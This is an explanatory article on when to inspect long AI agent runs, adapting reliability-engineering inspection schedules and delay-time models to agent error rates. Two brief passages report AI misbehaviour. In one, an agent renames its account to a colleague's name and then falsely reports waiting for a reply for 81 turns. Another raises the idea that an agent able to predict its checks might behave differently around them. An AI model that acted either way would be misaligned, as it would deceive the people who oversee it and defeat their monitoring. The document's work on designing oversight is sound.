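# When to check a long agent run: inspection schedules for deteriorating systems and rising error rates

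## The scheduling problem and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by itself, calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. A mistake can stay hidden for much of that time, so a person or program has to check the work now and then. An inspection schedule is a rule for when to check. Maintenance engineers have mathematical models that produce such schedules for machines with hidden faults, and if a machine wears out with age, the schedules usually call for more frequent inspections as it gets older. An agent's work may also get worse as a run goes on, but it doesn't follow that agents need the same schedule.

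Suppose an agent spends 100 steps adding a billing feature to a program. At step 20 it assumes that the database stores times in the local time zone, but it stores them in UTC. Nothing crashes, and the agent builds the remaining 80 steps on that assumption. Its owner can make only five checks, and one has to come at the end. The scheduling problem is to decide when to make the other four.

The table compares three ways of placing the checks. The comparison assumes that a check always spots the mistake, and that the agent then goes back to the last point that passed a check and redoes everything since. In the last column, the mistake happens at step 80 instead.

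| Checks after steps | Steps redone, mistake at step 20 | Steps redone, mistake at step 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 5, 12, 25, 50, 100 | 13 | 50 |
| 50, 75, 88, 95, 100 | 50 | 13 |

The owner can't know in advance when a mistake will happen, so they have to decide when to check based on how likely a mistake is at each stage of the work. Most of the terms below describe that likelihood.

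The example is invented, but the pattern is common. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,184 failed attempts by coding agents in *Failure as a Process*, using models of roughly the GPT-5 generation. In one attempt, the agent tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked and built a website in the wrong place. The first error message came at step 23, when the agent tried to save the work to version control. Acting on an unverified assumption was the most common cause of failure in the collection, at 30.7%. A hundred steps is long for such work but within the observed range. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), attempts average 28 steps on one software benchmark and 33 on another, and the longest reach 200.

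### Runs, steps, context, checks and rollback

A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, ending when the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time. It consists of steps in which the agent reasons, acts and reads the result. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) represents each step as a triple of thought, action and observation.

The context is the text a model can read when choosing its next step: the instructions, any files it has opened, and the record of the run so far. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it (its harness) may summarise or remove older material. A context reset means continuing a task with a cleared or summarised context. A long run therefore doesn't necessarily have a long context. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) treats the number of steps a task needs and the amount of text a model can attend to as logically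 independent, and criticises the literature for repeatedly conflating them.

A check is an inspection of the work so far by a test, a model or a person. These checks differ in price and in which problems they can detect. If the billing agent wrote its own tests after step 20, the tests probably rely on its assumption about time zones and will pass. An engineer who knows the database might spot the problem in a minute, but engineers are expensive.

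Rollback means returning to the last state that passed a check and redoing the work since. It is often not a complete remedy. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 95 failed runs and judge whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough. The model judged that it would have been in 35 runs. In 56 others, it judged that the trouble lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have met the same problem again. These judgements come from reading the records, and nobody reran the agents to test them. Rollback also can't undo some actions outside the agent's own state, such as sending an email.

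### The trade-off

Each check uses resources, and so does each step that the agent builds on an undetected error. Checking more often uses more resources for checks but reduces wasted work. Inspection models for machines have the same tradeoff. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* assigns a cost to each inspection and a loss to each unit of time between a breakdown and its discovery.

When a model does the checking, every check adds model calls, which can greatly increase delay and expense. *Sherlock* (2025), which describes a system for deciding which parts of an agent's work to verify, reports increases in both of up to 28.9 times on instruction-following benchmarks and 53.2 times on coding benchmarks.

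In *Cadence*, Wang and colleagues measured how the interval between checks affects both success and token use (tokens are the small chunks of text that models read and write). They had a second model review a coding agent's work every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps and offer advice, on 300 bug-fixing tasks. The agent working alone had failed 155 of these. It solved 14.19% of that group with a check every 15 steps and 23.87% with a check every 3 steps, while token use rose from 0.49 to 0.70 million. On the 145 tasks the agent had already solved alone, the more frequent checks raised token use from 0.30 to 0.45 million, with little left to gain. The two groups were based on a single earlier attempt, so some tasks would have had a different result on a second try anyway, but that applies equally at every interval.

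Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, put the trade-off into a formula. Take a task of $n$ steps with a check after every $m$. Each step goes wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others. A check never errs and costs as much as $c$ steps, and after a failed check the agent redoes the whole segment. The expected total cost, counted in steps, is

$$T(m) = \frac{n}{m}\,(m + c)\,(1-p)^{-m}.$$

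There are $n/m$ segments, and each attempt at one takes $m + c$ units of work. All $m$ steps are correct with probability $(1-p)^m$, so a segment needs $1/(1-p)^m$ attempts on average. With $n = 100$, $p = 2\%$ and $c = 5$, the expected total is about 612 units when checking after every step, 221 every 5 steps, 184 every 10 steps, 187 every 20 steps, and 792 when checking only at the end. The total is much higher at both extremes and varies little over a wide range between them.

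Zhao, Guo and their co-authors tried this on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with chains of 16 arithmetic steps and an error rate of about 5% per step. Of the intervals they tested, the one that required the least work was 4 steps when a check took as much work as one step, 8 when it took as much as four, and 16 when it took as much as sixteen, as the formula predicted.

However, the formula assumes the same $p$ at every step. Even in these short chains, the error rate varied sharply from one state to another. If $p$ drifts up or down over a run, equally spaced checks are no longer the obvious choice, and it helps to describe the drift precisely.

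### Survival and hazard

Let $T$ be the step at which the first mistake happens. The survival function is the chance of getting past step $t$ without one:

$$S(t) = P(T > t).$$

The hazard rate is the chance that the first mistake happens at step $t$, given that none has happened before:

$$h(t) = P(T = t \mid T > t-1) = \frac{S(t-1) - S(t)}{S(t-1)}.$$

The agent survives $t$ steps only if it survives each one in turn, so $S(t) = (1-h(1))(1-h(2))\cdots(1-h(t))$. With a constant hazard of 1% per step, the chance of a clean run of 100 steps is 37%.

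Because the hazard is conditional on no earlier mistake, it differs from the overall chance that the first mistake falls at a given step. If the hazard is 5% at every step, the chance that the first mistake falls exactly at step 50 is only about 0.4%, because few runs get that far without one. Someone who counted where first mistakes occur would find most of them early and might conclude that the agent improves with practice, even though its hazard is constant.

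The hazard here refers to the first mistake, which may come long before the failure becomes visible. Other studies use the same mathematics for other events. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, models the step at which an agent first makes a claim that ends its episode. An agent that reaches the 20-step limit without making such a claim counts as having survived at least 20 steps.

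If time flows continuously instead of coming in steps, the hazard becomes a rate per unit of time. With $f(t)$ as the probability density of the first mistake,

$$h(t) = \frac{f(t)}{S(t)}, \qquad S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\right).$$

The next table shows three imaginary agents, each with a 50% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. The first number in each cell is the chance that a run with no earlier mistakes has its first one during that block of 20 steps. The second is the share of runs still without a mistake at the end of the block.

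| Steps | Rising hazard | Constant hazard | Falling hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 2.7% / 97.3% | 12.9% / 87.1% | 26.7% / 73.3% |
| 21–40 | 8.0% / 89.5% | 12.9% / 75.8% | 12.0% / 64.5% |
| 41–60 | 12.9% / 77.9% | 12.9% / 66.0% | 9.4% / 58.5% |
| 61–80 | 17.6% / 64.2% | 12.9% / 57.4% | 8.0% / 53.8% |
| 81–100 | 22.1% / 50.0% | 12.9% / 50.0% | 7.1% / 50.0% |

A success rate for the whole run doesn't distinguish these agents, but an owner who can check the run five times would want to know which agent is running. The first 20 steps are about ten times as dangerous for the agent on the right as for the one on the left.

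All three columns come from one family of curves, the Weibull distribution, which reliability engineers use extensively to model failure times, as NIST's *Weibull Distribution*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, notes. With a scale $s$ and a shape parameter $k$,

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}, \qquad h(t) = \frac{k}{s}\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)^{k-1}.$$

The scale only stretches the curve along the time axis. The shape parameter sets the direction of the hazard through the exponent $k-1$. The hazard rises if $k$ is above 1, stays constant if $k$ is 1, and falls if $k$ is below 1. The table uses $k = 2$, $1$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}$. Each time the run doubles in length, the hazard doubles for $k = 2$ and drops by about 29% for $k = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Engineers say that a machine with a rising hazard is ageing, and the same word can describe agents. A Weibull hazard cannot change direction,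 so no single value of $k$ describes an agent that is error-prone at the start, settles down and then deteriorates.

### Which clock?

A hazard is a rate per unit of time or use, which for agents can be measured in at least four ways: steps taken, tokens in the context, elapsed time, and the time a human would need for the task. Engineers face the same choice with aircraft. *Alternative time scales and failure time models* (Duchesne and Lawless, 2000) lists age, flight hours and landings as different measures of use.

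Different clocks can give very different lengths for the same run. Wang and colleagues, in their study of failed runs, describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague where some code was. It renamed its own chat account to the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, but the agent changed something outside itself only twice. A check every ten steps would mostly have found the agent doing nothing. The number of steps also depends on how well the run is going. Repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so long runs are long partly because something went wrong.

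If agents get worse because their context is crowded, the natural clock is the number of tokens in the context. This clock is unusual because a context reset turns it back.

The best-known measurements of how agents handle long tasks are based on human time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates each task by how long a human expert takes to complete it and finds the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this length measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent works; on tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people. Analysts have used these data to estimate a hazard per human-minute. Treating that estimate as the hazard within a run requires what Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, calls the prefix assumption, which is that a ten-minute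 task carries the same risk as the first ten minutes of an hour-long one. The data can't be used to test this assumption because they don't include the same task at two lengths.

A hazard can rise on one clock and fall on another. Suppose an agent spends the first half of a run reading files, with each step taking ten seconds and carrying a 1% chance of a mistake. In the second half it runs slow test suites, with each step taking a minute and carrying a 2% chance. The hazard per step doubles, but the hazard per minute falls from about 6% to 2%. Finkelstein (2004), in *Alternative time scales for systems with random usage*, found a related effect for machines, where a sharply increasing failure rate can turn into a decreasing one when usage varies at random.

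So the advice to "check more often as the run goes on" is incomplete without a unit, such as steps or elapsed time. In the example just given, a check every ten steps means one every 100 seconds at the start and one every ten minutes towards the end, so the checks are evenly spaced in steps but grow further apart in time.

### Four answers

People who think about where the five checks should go could defend any of these:

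- Tighten the checks as the run goes on, as the classic models advise for a machine that ages.
- Space them evenly, with the same amount of work between one check and the next.
- Put most of them near the start, where a wrong assumption has the most work still to spoil.
- Give up the fixed timetable and let the observed condition of the run decide when to look next, as the *Cadence* monitor does by waiting longer after a mild verdict and returning to its shortest interval after a severe one.

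## Why ageing machines are inspected more often

The advice to inspect a machine more often as it ages goes back to a model that Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published in 1963. *Inspection Policies for the Detection of System Failure* (Munford, 1976) sets out their results in detail. The model covers machines that can fail without anyone noticing, such as a safety valve or a hospital's standby generator, which can look the same whether or not it works until somebody tries to start it.

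### The cost of looking and the cost of waiting

The machine starts in working order and fails at some unknown time $t$. Its owner inspects it at times $x_1, x_2, x_3$ and so on until an inspection reveals the failure. Each inspection costs $c_1$. Each unit of time between the failure and its discovery costs $c_2$.

For a standby generator, $c_2$ reflects the risk of a blackout while the generator is broken. Munford shows that $c_2$ is roughly the cost of one blackout without backup power divided by the average time between blackouts. If such a blackout costs a hospital \$1 million, and blackouts happen about once every 1,000 days, each day with a broken generator costs \$1,000 on average.

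If the machine fails between inspections $k$ and $k+1$, the owner pays for $k+1$ inspections and waits from $t$ until $x_{k+1}$. Weighting each possible failure time by its probability density $f(t)$ gives the expected cost, with $x_0 = 0$:

$$C = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \int_{x_k}^{x_{k+1}} \left[c_1(k+1) + c_2(x_{k+1} - t)\right] f(t)\,dt.$$

The best schedule minimizes $C$. To find it, suppose the owner postpones inspection $k$ by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ and leaves the others unchanged. Let $F(t) = 1 - S(t)$ be the chance that the machine has failed by time $t$.

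- The postponement does harm if the machine has already failed since the previous inspection, because the failure now stays hidden for $\varepsilon$ longer. The chance of this is $F(x_k) - F(x_{k-1})$, so the expected loss is $c_2\,\varepsilon\,[F(x_k) - F(x_{k-1})]$.
- It helps if the machine fails during the extra $\varepsilon$, which has probability $f(x_k)\,\varepsilon$. Inspection $k$ now catches a failure that would otherwise have stayed hidden until inspection $k+1$. That saves one inspection and a wait of $x_{k+1} - x_k$.

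At the best schedule these two effects cancel, since otherwise the owner could do better by moving the inspection. Setting them equal and rearranging gives

$$x_{k+1} - x_k = \frac{F(x_k) - F(x_{k-1})}{f(x_k)} - \frac{c_1}{c_2}.$$

This recurrence gives each inspection time from the two before it. Since $x_0$ is zero, the first inspection time determines all the others. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan found it by trial and error:

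1. Start with the $x_1$ at which the expected loss from undetected failure equals the price of one inspection, so that $c_2\int_0^{x_1} F(t)\,dt = c_1$.
2. Compute $x_2, x_3$ and so on from the recurrence.
3. If any interval comes out longer than the one before, $x_1$ was too late, so reduce it. If any interval comes out negative, $x_1$ was too early, so increase it. Then go back to step 2.

The procedure works for machines whose best inspection intervals shrink. It is fiddly because a small error in the first inspection time, $x_1$, grows with each later inspection. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, applied it to a machine with an average life of 200 units of time. First inspections at 122.889 and 122.941 both passed their test, but the fourteenth inspection came at 898 in one schedule and 963 in the other. The expected costs differed by only about 0.1%, so the precision hardly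 matters to the owner.

### A failure somewhere in 100 steps

One case is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose a failure is certain to happen during a run of 100 steps and is equally likely at every point. An inspection costs as much as two steps of undetected failure, so $c_1/c_2 = 2$.

The density $f$ is $1/100$ throughout, and the chance of a failure between two inspections is the length of the interval divided by 100. The fraction in the recurrence is therefore just the length of the previous interval, which leaves

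$$\text{next interval} = \text{previous interval} - 2.$$

The intervals also have to add up to 100, so with $n$ inspections the first interval must be $100/n + n - 1$ steps. Ten inspections give intervals of 19, 17, 15, 13, 11, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. Eleven would make the last interval negative, and nine would have a very slightly higher expected cost. The owner inspects after steps 19, 36, 51, 64, 75, 84, 91, 96, 99 and 100, so half of the scheduled inspections fall in the last quarter of the run. The owner stops on finding the failure, so on average fewer than four inspections take place. The expected cost is about 5% below that of the best evenly spaced schedule.

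If an inspection cost as much as eight steps of undetected failure instead of two, the best intervals would be 36, 28, 20, 12 and 4 steps, which is half as many inspections. Munford also gives the condition under which a single inspection at the end is best. In this example, an inspection would have to cost at least as much as 100 steps of undetected failure.

Nothing in the example wears out, and at the start of the run, failure is as likely to come at step 10 as at step 90. The hazard rises only because failure is certain by step 100, so a run that reaches step 90 without failing has just ten steps left in which to fail. At step $t$, the hazard is $1/(100 - t)$ per step, which is 1% at the start, 2% halfway through and 10% at step 90.

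An owner can arrive at nearly the same schedule without assuming a distribution of failure times. Munford describes a result by Derman (1961) for an owner who knows only that the machine will fail before a certain date and wants to minimise the worst possible expected cost. With 100 steps and the same prices, Derman's formula puts the first inspection at step 18.8. Each later interval is two steps shorter than the previous one, except the final interval, which is the same length as the one before it. By the time a late failure happens, the owner has already paid for several inspections, so the failure has to be found sooner to keep the total cost under the same limit. A designer may therefore tighten a schedule towards the end without thinking that the machine is ageing.

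### When the intervals shrink

It would be natural to guess that the best intervals shrink whenever the hazard rises. The theorem that Barlow, Hunter and Proschan proved requires something stronger. The density $f$ has to be a Pólya frequency function of order 2, or PF₂, a term that Munford takes from Karlin, Proschan and Barlow (1961), in *Moment Inequalities of Polya Frequency Functions*. One definition is that for every window length $a > 0$, the ratio

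$$\frac{f(t)}{F(t+a) - F(t)}$$

increases with $t$. Take a machine that is still working, and suppose that it is going to fail within the next ten hours. The condition means that the older the machine is, the more likely it is to fail right at the start of those ten hours. The same has to be true for a window of one hour, a hundred hours or any other length.

If the window is infinitely long, the denominator becomes $S(t)$ and the ratio becomes the hazard. Every PF₂ density therefore has a rising hazard (or a constant one, in the borderline case where the best intervals stay equal). A density with a rising hazard isn't always PF₂, because a rising hazard guarantees the condition only for the infinite window.

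The condition holds exactly when the logarithm of $f$ is concave, so these densities are now usually called log-concave, as in the title of *Log-Concave Probability and Its Applications*. A log-concave density can rise to a peak and then fall, but it can't have a second peak or jump upwards partway through.

Suppose the hazard is 1% per step up to step 54 and 4% from then on, with no fixed end and each inspection again counting as two lost steps. The hazard never falls, but this case breaks the condition because the density jumps fourfold at step 54. Solving the recurrence and comparing the candidates gives intervals of 19.8, 19.9 and 20.1 steps, followed by intervals of 9.4 steps for as long as the machine survives. The owner still inspects more often after the hazard rises, but the first three intervals lengthen slightly, which violates the rule that each interval is no longer than the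 last.

The proof of the theorem uses the fraction in the recurrence, which under the PF₂ condition grows with the machine's age if the interval length stays the same. So if one interval were longer than the one before, the next would be longer still. Munford shows, for a close variant of the model, that the intervals would then grow geometrically, and that no optimal schedule has intervals that grow this way.

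A Weibull density is PF₂ exactly when its shape parameter $k$ is at least 1, so within this family a rising hazard ($k > 1$) is enough to make the best inspection intervals shrink. When $k = 1$, the hazard is a constant $\lambda$ and the best intervals are all equal. Their length $x$ solves $e^{\lambda x} - \lambda x - 1 = \lambda c_1/c_2$. If the hazard is 1% per step and an inspection costs as much as two steps of undetected failure, $x$ is about 19.4 steps.

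Normal distributions also satisfy the condition, but lognormal ones don't, because their hazard rises to a peak and then falls. An agent that is error-prone at the start, settles down and later deteriorates doesn't satisfy it either. Kaio and Osaki call the assumption "really strong", and Munford wrote in 1976 that no theory existed for calculating the best schedule without it.

### The square-root rule

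*Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (Keller, 1974) gives a way to avoid the trial and error. If inspections are frequent, the owner can use a checking density $n(t)$, the number of checks per unit of time, instead of a list of dates.

Near time $t$, the gap between inspections is about $1/n(t)$. A failure is about equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap, so on average it waits for half of it, or $1/(2n(t))$. The owner goes on inspecting only while the machine has not failed, which has probability $S(t)$. The expected cost is then

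$$C = \int_0^\infty S(t)\left[c_1\,n(t) + \frac{c_2\,h(t)}{2\,n(t)}\right]dt.$$

The first term in the bracket is the rate of spending on inspections, and the second is the expected loss from late discovery. The owner can choose $n(t)$ separately at each moment, so it is enough to minimise the bracket. Its derivative with respect to $n$ is $c_1 - c_2h/(2n^2)$, which is zero when

$$n(t) = \sqrt{\frac{c_2\,h(t)}{2\,c_1}}.$$

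The owner turns the density back into dates by adding it up over time and scheduling an inspection whenever the running total reaches a whole number.

If the hazard quadruples, the best checking density therefore only doubles. At the old density, the loss from late discovery would quadruple. Doubling the density halves each wait, which brings that loss down to twice its old level. Spending on inspections also doubles, so the two are in balance again. Quadrupling the density would add as much to spending as it took off the loss, leaving the owner no better off than with the old density.

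In the 100-step example, the rule gives exactly the schedule found above. The density is $1/(2\sqrt{100-t})$, and its running total is $10 - \sqrt{100-t}$, which reaches 1 at step 19, 2 at step 36 and 3 at step 51.

Under the square-root rule, checks get closer together only gradually when ageing is moderate. With a Weibull hazard, the density of checks grows in proportion to $t^{(k-1)/2}$. Each time the age doubles, the gap between checks shrinks by 29% for $k = 2$, but by only 8% for $k = 1.25$. The imaginary agent with a rising hazard in the earlier table was nine times as likely per step to make its first mistake in the last 20 steps as in the first 20, so the rule would give it about three times as many checks in the last 20 steps.

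Munford and Shahani's method instead spaces inspections so that the machine has the same chance of failing in every interval. This makes the checking density roughly proportional to the hazard instead of its square root, so the intervals shorten faster as the machine ages. The next table compares the intervals for a Weibull machine with $k = 2$, a scale of 500 units of time and $c_1/c_2 = 10$, using inspection times from the chapter *Inspection Policies* in *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*.

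| Interval before inspection | Best schedule | Square-root rule | Equal risk per interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 205.6 | 177.8 | 246.0 |
| 2 | 102.0 | 104.5 | 101.9 |
| 3 | 84.7 | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| 5 | 69.0 | 71.9 | 58.1 |
| 10 | 53.4 | 56.0 | 39.9 |
| 14 | 47.3 | 49.8 | 33.5 |

In the best schedule, the interval between inspections shortens most at the start. The first interval is twice as long as the second, because a new machine of this type has almost no hazard. Between the fifth inspection and the fourteenth, the interval shrinks by less than a third.

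These differences have little effect on cost. For the machine with an average life of 200, where each inspection costs 20 and undetected failure costs 1 per unit of time, Kaio and Osaki found an expected cost of 95.11 for the best schedule, 95.39 for equal risk and 95.54 for the square-root rule. *Comparison of inspection policies* (1989) also found no significant differences for lifetimes that follow the Weibull distribution or the gamma, another common family of lifetime distributions. Kaio and Osaki recommend the square-root rule because it is easy to compute and needs no assumption about the shape of $f$. The rule also applies when the hazard is falling, and then it spaces inspections further apart over time.

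### Assumptions that an agent run may break

The owner of a generator can estimate $f$ from the records of many similar generators. An agent's owner rarely has comparable records, since models and tasks keep changing, and it isn't settled whether agents age at all. But the best checking density depends on the square root of the hazard, which reduces the effect of errors in the estimate. If the owner overestimates the hazard by a factor of two, the checking density is 41% too high, but the expected cost rises by only about 6%. With a fourfold error, it rises by 25%. A rough estimate of the hazard is therefore good enough, although the owner still needs some idea of whether the hazard rises or falls over time.

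The model also assumes that the failure time doesn't depend on the inspection schedule. Viscolani (1992) points out in *Random inspection schedules with non-decreasing intensity* that this is safe for valves but not for people. A taxpayer who knows when the inspector is coming can start paying just beforehand, so Viscolani makes the inspection times random. The same concern would apply to an agent that could predict its checks and behaved differently around them.

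Inspections in the model are perfect, so a pass proves that the machine is working. Kaio and Osaki drop this assumption for a machine with a constant hazard of 2% per unit of time. If each inspection has a 10% chance of missing a failure and never raises a false alarm, the best schedule has the first inspection after 15.1 units and another every 13.4 units after that. The first interval is longer because the machine is known to be working at the start, whereas it may already have failed even if it has just passed an imperfect inspection. Repeating an inspection helps in their model because each one has an independent chance of catching the failure. Repeating an agent's own tests wouldn't help in this way if the tests shared the agent's wrong assumption.

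Barlow, Hunter and Proschan model the machine only until its first failure is detected. In practice, the owner usually repairs it and keeps using it. If the repair makes the machine as good as new, the inspection schedule restarts with its long first interval. A rollback may or may not have this effect on an agent. If the agent gets worse because its context is crowded, correcting one file won't fix that, but resetting the context might.

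Zacks and Fenske (1972), in *Sequential Determination of Inspection Epochs for Reliability Systems*, studied a system with many components, in which an inspector replaces only the failed ones at each visit. They chose each interval to minimise the expected cost per hour until the next inspection. With Weibull lifetimes of shape 5/4, where components become more likely to fail with age, the best interval started at 58 hours and settled at about 59. Replacements kept the mix of old and new components nearly constant, so the system as a whole barely aged. With shape 3/4, where components become less likely to fail with age, the intervals grew from 148 hours to about 170.

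A failure may also lose the owner more than the time since it happened, which is all the basic model counts. A factory that can't tell when its machine went wrong has to scrap everything made since the last good inspection, and an agent's owner who uses rollback likewise loses all the work since the last good check. Munford worked out this version and proved that the intervals still shrink under the PF₂ condition. In the 100-step example, each interval would be one step shorter than the one before it, instead of two steps shorter.

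The best schedule can also depend on what the inspections are for. In *The Critical Horizon* (2026), which deals with multi-step reasoning, inspections help trace a final result back to the steps responsible for it. If every step loses the same share of the information needed for this tracing, evenly spaced inspections are best.

Finally, the machine in the model stays in service until someone finds that it has failed, whereas an agent run comes to an end, often with no mistake in it. Suppose the run still has 100 steps and each inspection still counts as a loss of two steps, but the chance of a failure during the run is 50% instead of 100%, still spread evenly. The owner makes the last inspection at step 100, when the run ends. The argument about postponing an inspection applies as before, so each interval is again two steps shorter than the last. But the hazard now rises only from 0.5%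 to 1% per step, and the schedule with the smallest expected loss has four inspections, at intervals of 28, 26, 24 and 22 steps. Inspecting every 25 steps would increase the expected loss by 0.4%.

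## The delay-time model and errors that stay hidden

The classic inspection model treats failure as sudden, so an inspection can only shorten the time a machine stays broken. But many machines give warning before they fail. A bearing may run hot for days before it seizes, and a mechanic who inspects it in that time can replace it. The operational researcher A. H. Christer built a model around this warning period, first for building maintenance, in work published in 1976 and 1982. *Delay Time Models of Industrial Inspection Maintenance Problems* (Christer and Waller, 1984) extended it to industrial plant.

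### A defect first, then a breakdown

In Christer's model, an inspection would reveal a defect from some time $u$ onward. If nobody removes the defect, it causes a breakdown at time $u + h$. The interval $h$, called the delay time, varies randomly from one defect to the next. An inspection can prevent the breakdown only if it falls between $u$ and $u + h$.

The delay time depends on the inspector as well as on the machine. In *Delay Time Modelling*, Wang gives the example of a car whose exhaust pipe falls off because a bracket has rusted through. The driver gets almost no warning, but a mechanic looking under the car could have seen the rust weeks or months earlier. If the cause is a loose bolt instead, the driver may hear a rattle for days.

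Wang considers the classic model appropriate for equipment such as fire extinguishers, whereas Christer's suits machines whose breakdowns are obvious at once.

A machine's hazard of breaking down can rise even when defects arise at a constant rate. Suppose that defects arise at 2% per step, and that the delay between a defect and the breakdown it causes is exponentially distributed with a mean of 5 steps. The hazard is zero at the start, because no defect has had time to develop, then 1.2% per step at step 5, 1.7% at step 10 and almost 2% at step 20. The interval between inspections should nevertheless stay the same, because a machine that has just passed a perfect inspection has no defects and develops them at the same rate as a new machine. An owner who recorded only breakdowns might mistake the rising hazard for ageing and start to inspect the machine more often.

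### How many defects become breakdowns

Suppose an inspection every $T$ steps always finds any waiting defect, and the owner removes it at once. Since defects arise at a constant rate, each one is equally likely to start at any point between two inspections.

Take a defect with a delay time of $h$. If $h$ is longer than $T$, the next inspection always comes in time. If $h$ is shorter, the defect causes a breakdown only if it starts more than $h$ steps before the next inspection, in other words during the first $T - h$ steps of the interval. The chance of that is $(T-h)/T$. Averaging over all delay times, with density $f(h)$, gives the probability that a defect becomes a breakdown:

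$$b(T) = \int_0^T \frac{T-h}{T}\,f(h)\,dh.$$

For exponential delay times with mean $\mu$, this works out as

$$b(T) = 1 - \frac{\mu}{T}\left(1 - e^{-T/\mu}\right).$$

With a mean delay of 5 steps, $b$ is about 0.21 for inspections every 2.5 steps, 0.37 for every 5 steps and 0.57 for every 10. Inspecting every 5 steps misses more than a third of the defects because many exponential delay times are much shorter than the mean. If every delay lasted exactly 5 steps, the same schedule would catch every defect.

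Choi (1997), in *Semi-Markov and Delay Time Models of Maintenance*, uses $b(T)$ to calculate how much time the machine is out of action. If defects arise at rate $\lambda$, an interval of length $T$ produces $\lambda T$ defects on average, of which $\lambda T\,b(T)$ become breakdowns. Each breakdown stops the machine for a time $d_b$ and each inspection stops it for $d_i$. The expected downtime per unit of time is then

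$$D(T) = \frac{\lambda T\,b(T)\,d_b + d_i}{T + d_i}.$$

This assumes that breakdowns are short compared with $T$. If $T$ counts only working time, that assumption isn't needed, and the loss per unit of working time is $\lambda\,b(T)\,d_b + d_i/T$. The table uses this second formula to show the losses per 100 working steps for a machine that develops defects at 2% per step and loses 20 steps to each breakdown and half a step to each inspection.

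| Inspection every | Share of defects that become breakdowns | Lost to breakdowns | Lost to inspections | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 steps | 21% | 8.5 | 20.0 | 28.5 |
| 5 steps | 37% | 14.7 | 10.0 | 24.7 |
| 10 steps | 57% | 22.7 | 5.0 | 27.7 |
| Never | 100% | 40.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 |

The best interval is 4.8 steps, but if each inspection took 2 steps or more, the owner would do better not to inspect at all. A new defect arises every 50 steps on average and waits 5 steps before causing a breakdown, so without inspections an average of 0.1 defects are waiting at any moment. An inspection can therefore prevent at most 0.1 breakdowns on average, which saves 2 steps.

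Choi also extends the model to inspections that sometimes miss a defect. With inspections every 5 steps, the share of defects that become breakdowns rises from 37% to 61% if each inspection has an independent 50% chance of detecting a waiting defect, and to 74% if that chance is 30%.

### Which changes call for closer inspections

If the defect rate, delay times and costs do not change, all intervals between perfect inspections are alike, and regular spacing is best. An owner has reason to inspect more often over time only if something changes during use.

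One such change is a higher defect rate. In the example above, doubling the rate to 4% shortens the best interval from 4.8 steps to 3.0. Doubling the loss from each breakdown has the same effect, because the formula contains only the product of the defect rate and the loss.

Delay times can also shorten, which reduces the best inspection interval, but this effect is weaker and eventually reverses. As the mean delay falls from 20 steps to 10, 5 and 2.5, the best interval falls from 8.1 steps to 6.1, 4.8 and 4.2. With much shorter delays, most defects turn into breakdowns before an inspection can find them, and the best interval lengthens again. Once the mean delay is 1.25 steps or less, inspections are no longer worthwhile.

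Wang (1992), in *Modelling Condition Monitoring Inspection Using the Delay-Time Concept*, considered a part that becomes more likely to develop a defect as it ages. The time until a defect follows a Weibull distribution with shape 1.68, and the delay time is exponential with a mean of 1.5 units. An inspection costs 15, replacing a defective part costs 50 and a breakdown costs 200. Wang's calculated schedule has intervals that shrink from 3.23 units to 1.60, 1.34 and eventually 0.95. Its expected cost over the life of the part is 141.17, compared with 148.43 for the best regular schedule, with inspections every 1.8 units. Regular spacing therefore costs about 5% more, though this comparison leaves out the added work of managing an irregular timetable.

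Wang's intervals then lengthen again, reaching 4.62 at the sixteenth inspection. Wang had not expected this, and it is probably an artefact of the calculation, which magnifies any small error in the first inspection time, as Barlow, Hunter and Proschan's does. Wang also used a method without this problem, which allows inspections only at multiples of half a unit. Its intervals are 3, 2 and then 1 until the end, and the expected cost is almost the same, at 141.49.

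Larger systems can have many defects at once. In *Solution algorithms for a nonhomogeneous multi-component inspection model*, Wang and Christer give a method for finding unequal inspection intervals for these systems when the rate of new defects changes over time.

### When the end date is fixed

Because an agent's run ends, its owner may care more about reaching the end safely than about the average loss per step. Cerone (1990), in *Inspection Interval for Maximum Future Reliability Using the Delay Time Model*, considers a machine that has to survive until a fixed date $t^*$. The owner can inspect it $m-1$ times, at a regular interval $T$, and repairs any defect found, which makes the machine as good as new. If the time until a defect and the delay time are both exponentially distributed, the best interval is exactly $t^*/m$. Four inspections in a 100-step run should then come after steps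 20, 40, 60 and 80.

Cerone's proof takes several pages of algebra, but a shorter argument works. Every inspection the machine reaches leaves it as good as new, so its chance of surviving to the end is the product of its chances of surviving each gap. Within a gap, the hazard of a breakdown starts at zero and rises as defects develop. If two gaps are equal, lengthening one and shortening the other by the same amount therefore adds more risk than it removes. This argument also rules out unequal schedules, which Cerone didn't consider.

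For the machine with a 2% defect rate and a mean delay of 5 steps, four evenly spaced inspections raise the chance of surviving 100 steps from 15% to 23%. Nineteen inspections, one every 5 steps, would raise it to 49%. When the gaps between inspections are long compared with the delay time, most defects appear and cause a failure before the next inspection.

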